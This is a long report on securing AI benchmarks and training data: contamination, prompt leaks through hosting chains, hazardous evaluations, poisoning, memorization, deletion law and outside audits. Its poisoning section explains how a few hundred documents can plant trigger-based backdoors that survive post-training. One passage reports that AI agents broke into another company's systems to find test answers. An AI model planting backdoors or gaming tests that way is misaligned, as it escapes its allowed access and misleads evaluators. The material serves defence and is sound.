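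OpenAI also recommends protecting published tests with a password. The password can be printed beside the download link, since the aim is to stop crawlers, which don't usually enter passwords. This doesn't stop a person from unpacking the file and posting it elsewhere, and it probably won't stop an AI agent that can read and follow the instructions. Encrypting only the answers helps more if the owner keeps the password secret, but people can still solve the questions themselves.

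With hosted scoring, the owner keeps the correct answers on its own server, and developers submit their model's answers and get back a score. This works well, but a developer can submit answers in small batches and use the changes in the score to deduce which ones were right. Limiting daily submissions and rounding the score slow this down. If the questions are secret too, the owner has to run the model itself, and sending the questions to the model is a harder problem.

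Fresh questions are the most reliable protection, because a model can't have trained on questions written after its training ended. They are also expensive. OpenAI had experts privately write the tasks for GDPval, its benchmark of office work, and trained reviewers mark the answers, an approach it calls resource-intensive. New questions may also be easier or harder than the old ones, which makes scores from different years hard to compare. The owner can run several models on both sets and adjust for the difference, but this works only if those models hadn't trained on the old set.

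The secrecy of a new question also depends on its author. A mathematician who writes a test problem knows the answer, may have discussed the problem with colleagues, and may later want to publish it.

### FrontierMath and the developer that owns the test

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred original mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch AI created it and announced it in November 2024. Few people knew that OpenAI had paid for the work until OpenAI announced its o3 model, which had a record score on the benchmark.

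Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms of its arrangement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problems and their solutions, except that Epoch would withhold the solutions to a set of 50 then in preparation. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement.

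Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about OpenAI's involvement. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that their confidentiality agreements covered only the problems, and relays a claim that most of them thought only Epoch would use their work. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with them. Its agreement with OpenAI never prevented it from telling them that an AI company was the sponsor.

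Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems, but the assurance that it wouldn't was weak. In the online discussion of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch described it as a verbal agreement. Such an agreement is hard to enforce, and it may not cover other uses that would raise the score, such as choosing between versions of a model or deciding which kinds of mathematics to train it on.

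According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in the benchmark's three lower tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, which holds the hardest problems, it had 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions, and Epoch withheld the other 20 problems completely. The Tier 4 arrangement protects the test better, because a company can pay mathematicians to solve the 53 problems it has without solutions, but it can't do that with problems it has never seen.

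Epoch made this comparison when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro before its release. In the lower tiers, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the held-out ones. A 10-point gap would appear if about 17% of the exposed problems had got into training, but it is only about 1.3 standard errors, so chance could easily have produced it. In Tier 4, the model solved 25% of the exposed problems and 55% of the held-out ones, the opposite of what contamination would cause. Epoch judged neither difference statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, had solved eight Tier 4 problems at least once, and five of those were held-out.

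The results are mildly reassuring about OpenAI's conduct, but the samples are too small to settle the question. They also don't address the other companies' complaint about fairness. OpenAI can study hundreds of problems to learn what the test requires, while its competitors get only the public samples. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* confirms that OpenAI still had exclusive access to part of the benchmark in November 2026.

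A developer can reasonably pay for a test, since good questions are expensive and someone has to fund them. It could avoid most of the suspicion that it trained on the test by never receiving the questions, or by promising in writing not to train on them and logging who opens the files.

### Sending secret questions to a hosted model

Most leading models run only on their developers' computers or on those of other hosting companies, so an evaluator has to send every test question to one of these companies. The evaluator can keep the answer key, but the company may have a commercial reason to keep the questions. After that, the test is no longer fully private. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, calls one of its sets "semi-private".

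Evaluators usually rely on zero data retention, a provider's promise not to store the prompts and answers it processes. HD Moore, chief research officer at the cybersecurity firm Dragos, tested such promises between July and November 2026 by sending nearly two million prompts to AI services. He planted unique secrets in them, including web addresses, passwords and access keys for cloud accounts that he controlled. No legitimate system had a reason to use these secrets. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which summarises a report by Ars Technica, each secret went into one request to one provider. When somebody used a secret, Moore therefore knew which request had exposed it.

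He found three kinds of failure, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*.

- Intruders had apparently broken into at least three hosting providers. They took a couple of hundred of the planted keys, tried some within hours, and used them for tens of thousands of requests to the cloud service.
- Companies that resell access to models could read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging features. They didn't have to break into anything.
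- Some providers appeared to ignore customers' privacy settings or their own policies. Several passed prompts sent to companies in the United States on to Chinese AI organisations, and one planted link turned up in a company's internal chat in China.

Moore found that a Chinese AI laboratory's systems visited the secret web addresses in more than half of the prompts sent to its models from July to October, and in about two-thirds of those marked for zero data retention or no data collection. These settings evidently gave no protection on the routes used.

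A visit to a link doesn't always prove that somebody stored the prompt, because software might check the link immediately and then discard everything. Such a check can't explain the late visits. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* reports that someone in China opened a link 24 days after Moore sent it, and that several devices opened it afterwards. The same article cautions that the experiment doesn't show that every provider discloses its customers' prompts. Dragos published the results on 19 November 2026. Moore's main advice was to run models on one's own computers or deal directly with a major provider, which suggests that he sees the greatest risk in the chain of intermediaries.

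A promise of zero data retention binds only the company that made it or, as Moore puts it, "a privacy flag only binds the first hop". An evaluator may send a question to a router, a service that picks the cheapest host for each request. The router passes it to a reseller, who passes it to a hosting company. Unless each contract repeats the promise, the question may end up on the servers of a company that never agreed to delete it. Developers have the same problem with data vendors, except that a prompt can pass through the whole chain in a second.

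The experiment probably understates the risk to test questions. A thief who finds an access key will try it, which reveals the theft, but a question copied into someone's training data leaves no trace except a better score. However, criminals looking for keys have no use for test questions, so most thefts of this kind would harm a test only if the stolen prompts later spread.

An evaluator can reduce the risk in several ways:

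- Sign a contract directly with the developer and refuse any route through a reseller.
- Send dummy questions with planted links first, and wait a few weeks to see whether anyone opens them.
- Keep some questions that never go to a hosted model, and use them later to check whether scores on the others have become inflated.
- Record which provider received which question and when, so that a suspicious score leads to a short list of companies.

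The risk of a leak also grows with the number of providers tested. If each provider has an assumed 2% chance of leaking a question set, testing 20 models from 20 providers gives about a 33% chance of at least one leak. An evaluator could limit exposure by sending the whole test only to the few most important models and a random part of it to the others.

The model being tested may also look for the answers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents reached another company's systems while taking a test and looking for information that would help them do well on it. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* treats the incident as a warning to defenders. An answer key therefore shouldn't be on any network that the model could conceivably reach.

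### The EU code and outside evaluators' test runs

When an outside evaluator tests a model on its developer's computers, the questions go to the company with the most to gain from a good result. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* promise not to keep or study outside evaluators' questions or the model's answers unless the evaluators have expressly agreed.

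If a developer stores an evaluator's questions, they could end up in a later model's training data. The developer could also undermine the evaluation without storing them. By using software to analyse the questions as they arrived, it could learn that the evaluator was interested in, say, one family of toxins. It could then train its model to refuse questions about that family and leave similar weaknesses elsewhere. The evaluator's second round would show an improvement, but mostly because the first round had revealed what was being tested.

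The rule conflicts with ordinary safety monitoring. Developers scan prompts for signs of misuse and keep some of those they flag, and an evaluator who asks a long series of questions about pathogens will look like a customer they should investigate. The developer can exempt the evaluator's account from monitoring, which the evaluator would need anyway to get answers. But the exemption also identifies the account as a tester's, so the developer's systems could treat it differently from an ordinary customer's. Evaluators can partly check for this by also sending some harmless questions through an ordinary account and comparing the answers.

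An evaluator can't see what happens on the developer's servers, so the rule mostly depends on trust and on what the AI Office can find out. Planted links would reveal some violations. The rule binds a cloud company that hosts the model only if that company has signed the code or its contract with the developer repeats the rule. It covers only the most advanced models, and only independent outside evaluators, so a university group that tests a model through an ordinary subscription has to rely on the provider's usual terms.

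The code's rule that evaluators receive relevant training data where appropriate could help more, because an evaluator with access to the corpus could search it for the test questions. That would replace a statistical guess about contamination with a direct check, at least for exact copies. Few developers will want to let outsiders search a whole corpus, but developers could run the search themselves, using fingerprints of the questions supplied by the evaluator, while an assessor embedded in the company watches.

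### Tests that are dangerous to read

A test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon has to contain questions whose answers would be useful for that purpose. Its owner therefore has two reasons for secrecy, which sometimes call for different precautions. The owner has to keep the test from the people who train models so that scores stay meaningful, and from nearly everyone, including people with no connection to AI, to protect the public.

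| Part of the test | Who may open it | What others receive |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Each author sees their own; reviewers and the evaluation team see the whole set | A few harmless examples in the same format |
| Answers and marking scheme | Markers with approval for this test, in a controlled room | A general description of the subjects |
| The model's answers | The same markers | Scores and conclusions, without the technical steps |

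The model's answers can be the most dangerous part of an evaluation. The EU code entitles evaluation teams, where appropriate, to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, so the recorded answers may contain material that the public version would refuse to produce. A reader may learn more from them than from the questions. A good marking scheme is nearly as dangerous, because it lists the steps that a correct answer must include.

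Evaluators should remove from published reports the technical steps, any agent names that would reveal which methods worked, and any example of the model correcting a common mistake. They can still publish the number of questions, the authors' qualifications, human experts' scores on the same test and the margin of error. If the subject involves state secrets, as questions about nuclear weapons may, government staff would probably have to write and mark the test, and the developer would get the verdict without seeing the questions.

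Bloomfield and colleagues designed their five biosecurity levels for biological data used to train models, and the levels apply only in part to tests. The levels and their controls apply unchanged to a test for a model that predicts how viruses behave, because the answer key consists of measured results. Those results are the same kind of data as the sequences that improved Evo 2's predictions, so anyone who gets the key can train a model on it. At the highest level, nobody should receive a copy, and the owner would run the test inside a secure computing environment.

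Plain-language questions fit the levels less well. A few hundred of them teach a model little compared with thousands of measurements, but one answer may help a person a great deal. The owner therefore needs to classify them by what a human reader could do with the answer, which puts them much closer to the ordinary Restricted level. Classifying them by what a model could learn would set the level too low.

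To run the test inside the owner's secure environment, the developer would have to bring its model there. But it guards its weights as closely as the owner guards the test, so each side would want the other to hand over its secret first. Confidential computing may solve this problem. It uses special processors that keep data encrypted even from the machine's administrators and can prove to both sides which program is running. The EU code already mentions it as a way to protect weights in use. The same machine could hold the test questions, as long as both sides trust the hardware and agree on what may leave it, which could be as little as a single score.

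The effect of contamination also depends on the safety test. A model trained on the answers to a test of dangerous knowledge looks more dangerous than it is. Because a high score could delay a release, the developer has a commercial reason to keep that test out of its training data. A model trained on a test of whether it refuses dangerous requests looks safer than it is, because it has learned to refuse those particular requests, and the developer benefits from the error. Refusal tests therefore need stricter separation from the training team than knowledge tests do, even if their contents are less hazardous.

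### Checking a test that nobody may read

Keeping an evaluation set secret helps prevent models from being trained on it, but also makes its errors harder for outsiders to find. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives the original benchmark's size as 350 problems. In June 2026, Epoch released a new version after finding errors in 42% of them, correcting 135 problems and removing 12. Companies and journalists had been comparing models by their scores on the flawed version for about a year and a half, and hardly anyone outside Epoch and OpenAI could have noticed the errors.

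Publishing a test doesn't guarantee that anyone finds its faults. SWE-bench Verified was public, and three experts had reviewed every problem before its release, but it still took OpenAI 18 months to announce that many of the hardest problems had faulty checks. Public access did let others confirm the audit, since anyone can look up a function name that a problem's description leaves out, but outsiders can't confirm Epoch's 135 corrections in the same way.

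The errors in the old FrontierMath answers may help detect contamination. If a model gave the same wrong answer as a faulty key, it had probably seen the key, because a model that solved the problem itself would seldom make exactly that mistake. Epoch could compare each model's old answers with the faulty keys it has since corrected. This would be a sharper test than the difference between two percentages, and Epoch wouldn't have to publish any problems.

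Owners of secret tests can allow more checking than they usually do. Epoch has published 12 FrontierMath problems, with full records of models' attempts at them, so outsiders can see how it runs the test. Outsiders can infer little about the quality of the other problems from these 12 unless Epoch chose the samples at random. An owner could instead invite reviewers from several competing companies or universities to check a random selection under a confidentiality agreement. The owner would then have to retire any questions seen by reviewers who work for developers.

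The owner can also publish a digital fingerprint of the whole test before testing the first model. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the questions, but if the owner later releases them, anyone can confirm that the owner didn't change any after seeing the results. Releasing old questions a year or two after their last use would let critics examine the scores while they still mattered somewhat. If a test's answers are dangerous, its owner can't release the questions, because the answers don't become safer with age. Instead, a second team with the same approvals would have to re-mark a sample of the models' answers, and the public would see only how often the two teams agreed.

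## Integrity, retention and deletion

Developers need to use fingerprints to protect training data as well as tests, because a model learns from whatever the files contain when it trains.

### Integrity and provenance

In the usual sense, a file has integrity if it hasn't changed since it arrived, even if it is full of false medical advice. The NSA sheet uses a broader definition from US intelligence agencies, under which integrity also depends on how far the data's origin and history justify trusting it. Fingerprints can show that a file hasn't changed, but a developer needs its provenance, the record of that origin and history, to decide whether to accept it at all.

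Under the agencies' method, software calculates a cryptographic hash of each file at intake. The hash is a short string that comes out completely different if a single character of the file changes. The person who accepts the file signs the hash with a key that only they hold. Anyone who later revises the file saves a new version and signs it with their own key. Every arrival and revision goes into a ledger that accepts new entries but no edits. Software checks the ledger's certificate before each training run, and if the check fails, the agencies say to abort the run and audit the whole database.

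Developers can enforce the no-edits rule by including each entry's fingerprint in the next entry. Changing entry 40 then invalidates entry 41 and everything after it. An administrator who controls the whole ledger could change an entry and recalculate all the later ones, so someone outside the administrator's team should keep a copy of the latest fingerprint.

### Tracing one altered file

In this invented example, a vendor delivers 400 files of legal tasks. The fingerprints have four characters here, while real ones typically have 64.

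| Entry | Date | File | Fingerprint | Signed by | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March | leases-112, version 1 | 8c1e | Intake engineer | Arrived from the vendor |
| 2 | 10 March | leases-112, version 2 | 5d90 | Data steward | Corrected two answers |
| 3 | 28 March | All 400 files | All match | Checking software | Routine check |

On 2 April a training job starts, and the software recalculates the fingerprints. Those of 399 files match, but the fingerprint of leases-112 is now e37b, which is not in the ledger, so the job stops. The team fetches a backup of version 2, confirms that its fingerprint is 5d90, and compares the two texts. One answer now says that a landlord may keep a deposit without giving a reason.

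The ledger shows that the change came after 28 March and that nobody signed for it, but not who made it. Three accounts could write to the folder, and the storage log shows that one of them saved this file at 2:14 a.m. on 30 March. The investigators can start with that account, though an intruder may have stolen it.

This method catches people who bypass the ledger, but if the steward had put the false answer into version 2 and signed it, every check would have passed. Her signature would help only once someone noticed the model's odd advice about deposits. They could then look up who last changed the lease files and review everything else she had signed.

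### Poisoning with 250 documents

Signatures also don't protect against data that was bad when it arrived, and most of a training corpus comes from websites that anyone can edit or set up. The NSA sheet describes attackers who change Wikipedia pages just before the site takes its twice-monthly snapshot. Developers who download the snapshot get the false text even if volunteers correct the live page minutes later. According to the analysis the agencies cite, this method could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia.

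Researchers used to measure poisoned data as a share of the training corpus, often assuming 0.1%. That was fairly reassuring for large models, because 0.1% of several trillion tokens is more text than most attackers could plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), mainly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether an attack's success depends on that share.

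The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models got more clean text, as they would in practice. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. A hidden response to a trigger like this is called a backdoor.

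The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this made almost no difference to the attack's success. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

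Headlines about "250 documents" tend to omit the limits of these results. Models are easy to teach to produce gibberish, and nobody gains much from making them do so. The largest model tested was far smaller than today's leading ones. The researchers didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives realistic post-training, and they found that further training on clean data slowly weakened one of their backdoors.

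*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tests whether backdoors survive post-training in models that run commands on a computer. Poison made up 0.1% of the corpus, a far larger share than Souly and colleagues needed, so the experiment doesn't replicate theirs. When the poisoned documents declared the behaviour, models with 4 billion parameters gave the attacker's response to the trigger on one test set 1.1% of the time after pre-training and 12.5% after all the post-training stages. When the documents demonstrated the behaviour instead, the success rate on the same test set fell to zero. The models almost never gave the attacker's response without the trigger, so ordinary testing would probably have missed the backdoor.

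A backdoor can therefore survive post-training, and a few hundred documents can plant a simple one. Nobody has yet shown publicly that a few hundred documents can plant a harmful backdoor that survives post-training in a model as large as the leading developers' models. Relying on clean data to dilute the poison would still be unwise. The NSA sheet, published five months before the study by Souly and colleagues, suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" the poison. For backdoors like these, that advice looks weak unless the model trains on the clean data after the poison.

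### Who may add data

Access lists mostly control who can read a dataset, but the poisoning results concern who can write to it. A public benchmark can be open to all readers but needs strict limits on who can edit it. A contract worker may see only her own tasks, yet everything she writes may be used to train the model. Strangers who could edit Scale AI's rating manuals were in a similar position.

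A developer should therefore keep a separate, usually shorter, list of the people and programs that can add to each dataset. A second person can approve additions, as with access to Restricted data. Limiting how much each contributor supplies also helps. If an attack needs 250 tasks and nobody may contribute more than 50 to a dataset, a single dishonest worker can't carry it out. Someone with five rented accounts still could, which is another reason to find out who is behind an account. Programs need caps too, because a compromised AI agent that writes 50,000 practice dialogues could supply 200 times the number of documents in the study.

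None of these measures work for the open web, where the developer can't choose who writes the content. The agencies suggest trusting a claim only if it appears on many separate sites, so that an attacker would have to control many sites. Filters also make poisoning harder. If a filter removes 99% of poisoned documents, the attacker has to plant 25,000 to get 250 through, and that many are easier to notice.

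### Four layers of deletion

Developers delete data because its purpose has ended, because a person asks them to, or because a court or contract requires it. Data can't leak once every copy is gone, but copies that few people know about are usually harder to delete than the main file.

| Layer | What deleting it takes | What tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The file | Erase it, or destroy the key that decrypts it | Copies remain on laptops and vendors' servers |
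| Backups | Wait for the schedule to overwrite them, or destroy the key | Restoring an old backup brings the file back |
| Derived datasets | Find them through lineage records, then remove the items or rebuild | A translation or summary has a different fingerprint |
| Trained weights | Retrain without the data, or delete the model | Nobody can reliably check any cheaper method |

Because of backups, companies promise to delete data within a set period rather than immediately. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says that a deleted ChatGPT conversation disappears from the user's account immediately and from the company's systems within 30 days, unless OpenAI must keep it for legal or security reasons. Destroying encryption keys is faster. If each conversation has its own key, erasing that key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those in backups,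 but it doesn't affect copies that somebody decrypted and saved elsewhere.

### Text that models can recite

Deleting the file and its copies is not enough if someone can recover the text from a model trained on it. A model's weights are probably too small to hold most of its training corpus. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 60 terabytes of text, which is more than 400 times the size of the 70-billion-parameter version's weights, at about 140 gigabytes. But a novel takes up less than a megabyte, so the weights could still hold particular books, especially those that appear in the corpus many times.

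*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) measures memorization by giving a model 50 tokens from a book and calculating the probability that it would produce the next 50 word for word. Results varied widely across 200 books and 14 models. For some books, most models had memorized little, while the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and 3.1 appeared to have memorized most of several books, and some of them entirely.

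That method needs direct access to the model's probabilities. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tried to extract books from four commercial models through their ordinary interfaces, starting from each book's opening words. The researchers got two complete books still in copyright, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*, out of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly word for word. They tested only fourteen books, too few to show how common this is. In most cases the output followed the book for part of the first chapter and then diverged. The researchers ran the procedure only once in most experiments and call their results a loose lower bound, so a failed attempt doesn't show that a model no longer retains a book.

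### Whether a model contains its training data in law

European privacy regulators haven't agreed on whether a trained model contains personal data. Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in a 2024 discussion paper that a language model doesn't store personal data, because its weights hold patterns and not records. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, was more cautious in December 2024. It said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could identify people from the model or extract their data by querying it, and that regulators must assess each model individually. If a developer used the data unlawfully, regulators may order it to delete the dataset or even the model.

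Under that test, weights that are anonymous one year could become personal data the next if someone publishes a better extraction method. A developer that claims its weights are anonymous therefore has to keep testing them.

Two first-instance copyright rulings in November 2025 differed on whether a trained model contains copies of its training data. In a case brought by the picture agency Getty Images, the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image model wasn't an "infringing copy" because its weights didn't store the pictures. A week later, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, the German music-rights society, that OpenAI's models did contain copies of the lyrics of nine songs. Differences in the facts help reconcile the rulings, because simple prompts brought out the lyrics nearly intact, whereas the London judge accepted that Stability's weights held no copies. Read together, the rulings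 make the answer depend on what a particular model has memorized, which is close to the privacy regulators' position.

US regulators have avoided the question of whether a model still contains its training data by treating the model as a product of wrongdoing. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete facial-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. The Commission didn't have to show that any picture could be recovered from the models.

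### Removing what a model has learned

Retraining a model without the deleted data is the only method certain to remove its influence, but doing this for each request would cost far too much for a leading model. Developers can reduce the cost by splitting the data in advance, training a separate small model on each part, and retraining only the model whose part contained the deleted item. This still guarantees removal, but a group of small models is usually worse than one large model, so the approach suits simple classifiers better than chatbots.

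Other methods, known as machine unlearning, adjust the finished weights so that the model stops giving certain answers. Tests can show that it no longer gives those answers to the questions tried, but not that the information is gone. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues compressed models that had undergone unlearning, as is routinely done to make models cheaper to run. Before compression, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. Afterward they had 83%, so most of it was evidently still in the weights.

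Output filters are further from deletion because they block certain answers without changing the weights. OpenAI uses one to keep its models from reciting protected books and news articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). A filter protects authors from most users but not from someone who steals the weights. A developer that has only filtered or unlearned something should say so, and shouldn't tell the person concerned that it has deleted their data.

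Preventing memorization is easier than removing memorized text from a trained model. A model is much more likely to memorize text that appears many times, so removing duplicates before training makes it less likely to reproduce that text. The NSA sheet recommends removing duplicates for a different reason: they make a model less accurate on new material.

### An append-only record and a right to erasure

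A ledger that nobody may edit appears to conflict with the GDPR, which lets people have their personal data erased. The agencies partly acknowledge the problem by adding that developers may need to delete old material that is no longer relevant. Most of the conflict disappears if the ledger holds only fingerprints, dates and signatures, and the conversations are kept in ordinary storage. The developer can then delete a patient's conversation at her request and add a ledger entry recording the deletion.

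The fingerprint of a deleted conversation remains in the ledger, and it can be personal data too. A fingerprint can't be reversed, but short contents can be guessed. There are only ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer can quickly fingerprint them all and find the match. The developer can prevent this by mixing a long random number into each item before fingerprinting it and storing that number with the data. Once the developer deletes both, nobody can recover the contents by guessing. The European Data Protection Board's draft guidance on blockchains, which raise the same problem, recommends much the same design.

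Deleting a conversation also means that nobody can later check whether it was poisoned or exactly reproduce the training run that used it. Developers must accept this loss when the law requires them to erase personal data. When they have a choice about keeping poisoned data, they should keep an isolated copy for investigators.

### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

A court can order a company to keep data it has promised users it will delete. In the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company on 13 May 2025 to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". According to LexBlog's *Too Big to Preserve* (2025), the order covered, among other things, temporary chats, answers sent to business software, and data that OpenAI would otherwise have erased at a user's request or under privacy law.

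The plaintiffs wanted evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles, but such evidence was disappearing after 30 days. The order to preserve it also affected millions of people who weren't part of the lawsuit. OpenAI called the demand an overreach and appealed. Meanwhile, it put the logs in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open. Two weeks after the order, the judge clarified that it didn't apply to ChatGPT Enterprise. Customers with zero data retention were also unaffected, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve.

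European users had a particular grievance because the GDPR lets a company refuse erasure on the basis of a legal obligation only if that obligation comes from EU or member state law. A separate exception for defending legal claims might have covered OpenAI, but it's hard to see how a dispute in New York made it necessary to keep every European user's deleted chats.

Both sides agreed to the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated 9 October. It ended OpenAI's general preservation duty as of 26 September, about four and a half months after the duty began. OpenAI must still keep the data it had already set aside, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It must also keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to about 90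 website domains that the news publishers had identified, wherever the user is. OpenAI may therefore still be unable to erase the conversations of a few European users.

Courts can also order a company to produce data it holds. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that OpenAI was fighting an order to hand over 20 million conversations sampled from December 2022 to November 2024. Those conversations predated the preservation order, so OpenAI had kept them under its normal practices. Bloomberg Law also reports that the magistrate judge ordered it in March 2026 to produce another 88 million logs. A developer can best protect its users from such demands by setting a short retention period before any dispute begins. Shortening it once a lawsuit is likely can amount to destroying evidence.

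### The books Anthropic agreed to destroy

Anthropic downloaded millions of books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and agreed to pay $1.5 billion to the owners of about 480,000 of them to settle a lawsuit brought by authors. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) also requires the company to destroy the downloaded files and every copy that originates from them within 30 days of final judgment, and to certify in writing to the authors' lawyers that it has done so.

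The settlement's deletion clause covers the downloaded files, their backups and at least some datasets derived from them. To comply, Anthropic has to know which copies came from the downloads, including any that a researcher filtered or renamed years ago. It may keep copies it scanned from printed books, even of the same titles, so it also has to tell nearly identical texts apart by their origin. Andrews, in *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI data deletion*, reads the settlement as a warning to companies without strong provenance records.

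The clause doesn't cover trained weights. Anthropic states in the agreement that no part of either library was in the training corpus of any model it has released commercially. An author who objected to the settlement asked for AI models to be deleted as well. The US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that request as going beyond the settlement in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

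Researchers extracted a near-complete copy of *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement, because the model could have learned the book from a scanned copy or from text that others had posted online. But the example shows why provenance records matter for weights too, since the extracted text doesn't reveal which copy it came from and outsiders have to rely on the company's account.

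The judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, so under the agreement's definitions the deadline for destruction was 19 August. Appeals don't obviously change that deadline, since the agreement ties payments, but not destruction, to the end of any appeals. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) describes three appeals, two of them from law firms that want a share of the fees. The official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, listed the first payments as expected in the week of 23 November.

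Under another term, the agreement doesn't require anything inconsistent with Anthropic's existing duties to preserve evidence, so the company may have to keep the pirated books much longer. Writer Beware reports that 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement have filed their own joined lawsuits over the downloads, and the files are probably evidence in those. If Anthropic has to keep the files, it should block researchers' access to them, as OpenAI did with its users' logs, and destroy them when the last case ends.

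### Images of child sexual abuse in a corpus

When a developer finds sexual images of children in its data, it has to report them, preserve them as evidence, stop people from seeing them and delete them. It can't do all of this at once. Possessing the images is a crime in most countries, so the developer can't keep them while it decides what to do, but deleting them immediately may destroy evidence that would help police find a child.

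US federal law sets an order for online service providers. A provider that learns of apparent material must report it as soon as reasonably possible to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police. The report triggers a duty to preserve the material for a year. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended this from 90 days, raised the fines for failing to report, and required providers to store the material in line with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Few employees may have access, and the provider must destroy the images if a law-enforcement agency asks. In practice, a developer should take these steps:

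1. Stop every job that reads the affected files, and block access to them.
2. Bring in the legal team. Nobody should open, copy or email an image to confirm what it is.
3. Report to NCMEC, including where and when the crawler or supplier got each file.
4. Move the material to isolated, encrypted storage that only named people can reach.
5. Remove it from the corpus and from every dataset derived from it, using fingerprints.
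6. Destroy the preserved copy when the year ends, unless the authorities need it for longer.

These rules were written for companies that host other people's files. A firm that offers a chatbot to the public probably counts as a provider, but a university group or nonprofit that assembles a dataset may not. If it doesn't, it has no duty to report, but it also lacks the legal protection providers get when they preserve evidence, and the ban on possession still applies. Such a group should call a lawyer and the authorities before doing anything with the files. US law also doesn't require providers to search for the images, so a developer that never scans its corpus never gains the knowledge that would require it to report.

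The best-known case is LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to captioned images that the German nonprofit LAION published in 2022 and developers used to train image generators. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries that he suspected led to child sexual abuse images. He found them mostly by comparing fingerprints with lists of known images, and organisations that may lawfully handle such images confirmed about a thousand. LAION withdrew the dataset and in August 2024 published a cleaned version with 2,236 links removed. LAION held only links, so it had no images to preserve or destroy, and it could only ask people who had downloaded the images to delete them.

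Abuse images have since been found in other kinds of data. In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection said it had found about 680 known or suspected abuse images in NudeNet, a dataset that researchers had used for years to build nudity detectors. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that NCMEC had received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, most of them from Amazon, which had found the material while screening training data. Amazon said it had removed the images before training. NCMEC said it could do little with the reports because they didn't include the source of the images. Crawler records of the address and time of each download would have given police a starting point for an investigation.

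## Outside evaluators, audits and staff who speak out

The public has only Amazon's word that it removed the abuse images before training. Outsiders also can't check most promises companies make about who can open their datasets, how long they keep the data and what they have destroyed. Independent reviewers could replace some of this trust with evidence, but each one could also leak what they see.

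A few careful outside evaluators add little risk of a leak. If each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking per year, as assumed earlier, 60 employees have a 5.8% chance of at least one leak. Adding six evaluators who are as likely to leak as employees raises that to 6.4%, and adding six who are five times as likely raises it to 8.6%.

The greater danger is that one evaluator may hold several developers' secrets, much as a data vendor does. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR (2026) says its policy sorts sensitive information into six levels, from public to siloed within the organisation. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March, which worked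 only for public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near-misses and increased its security spending.

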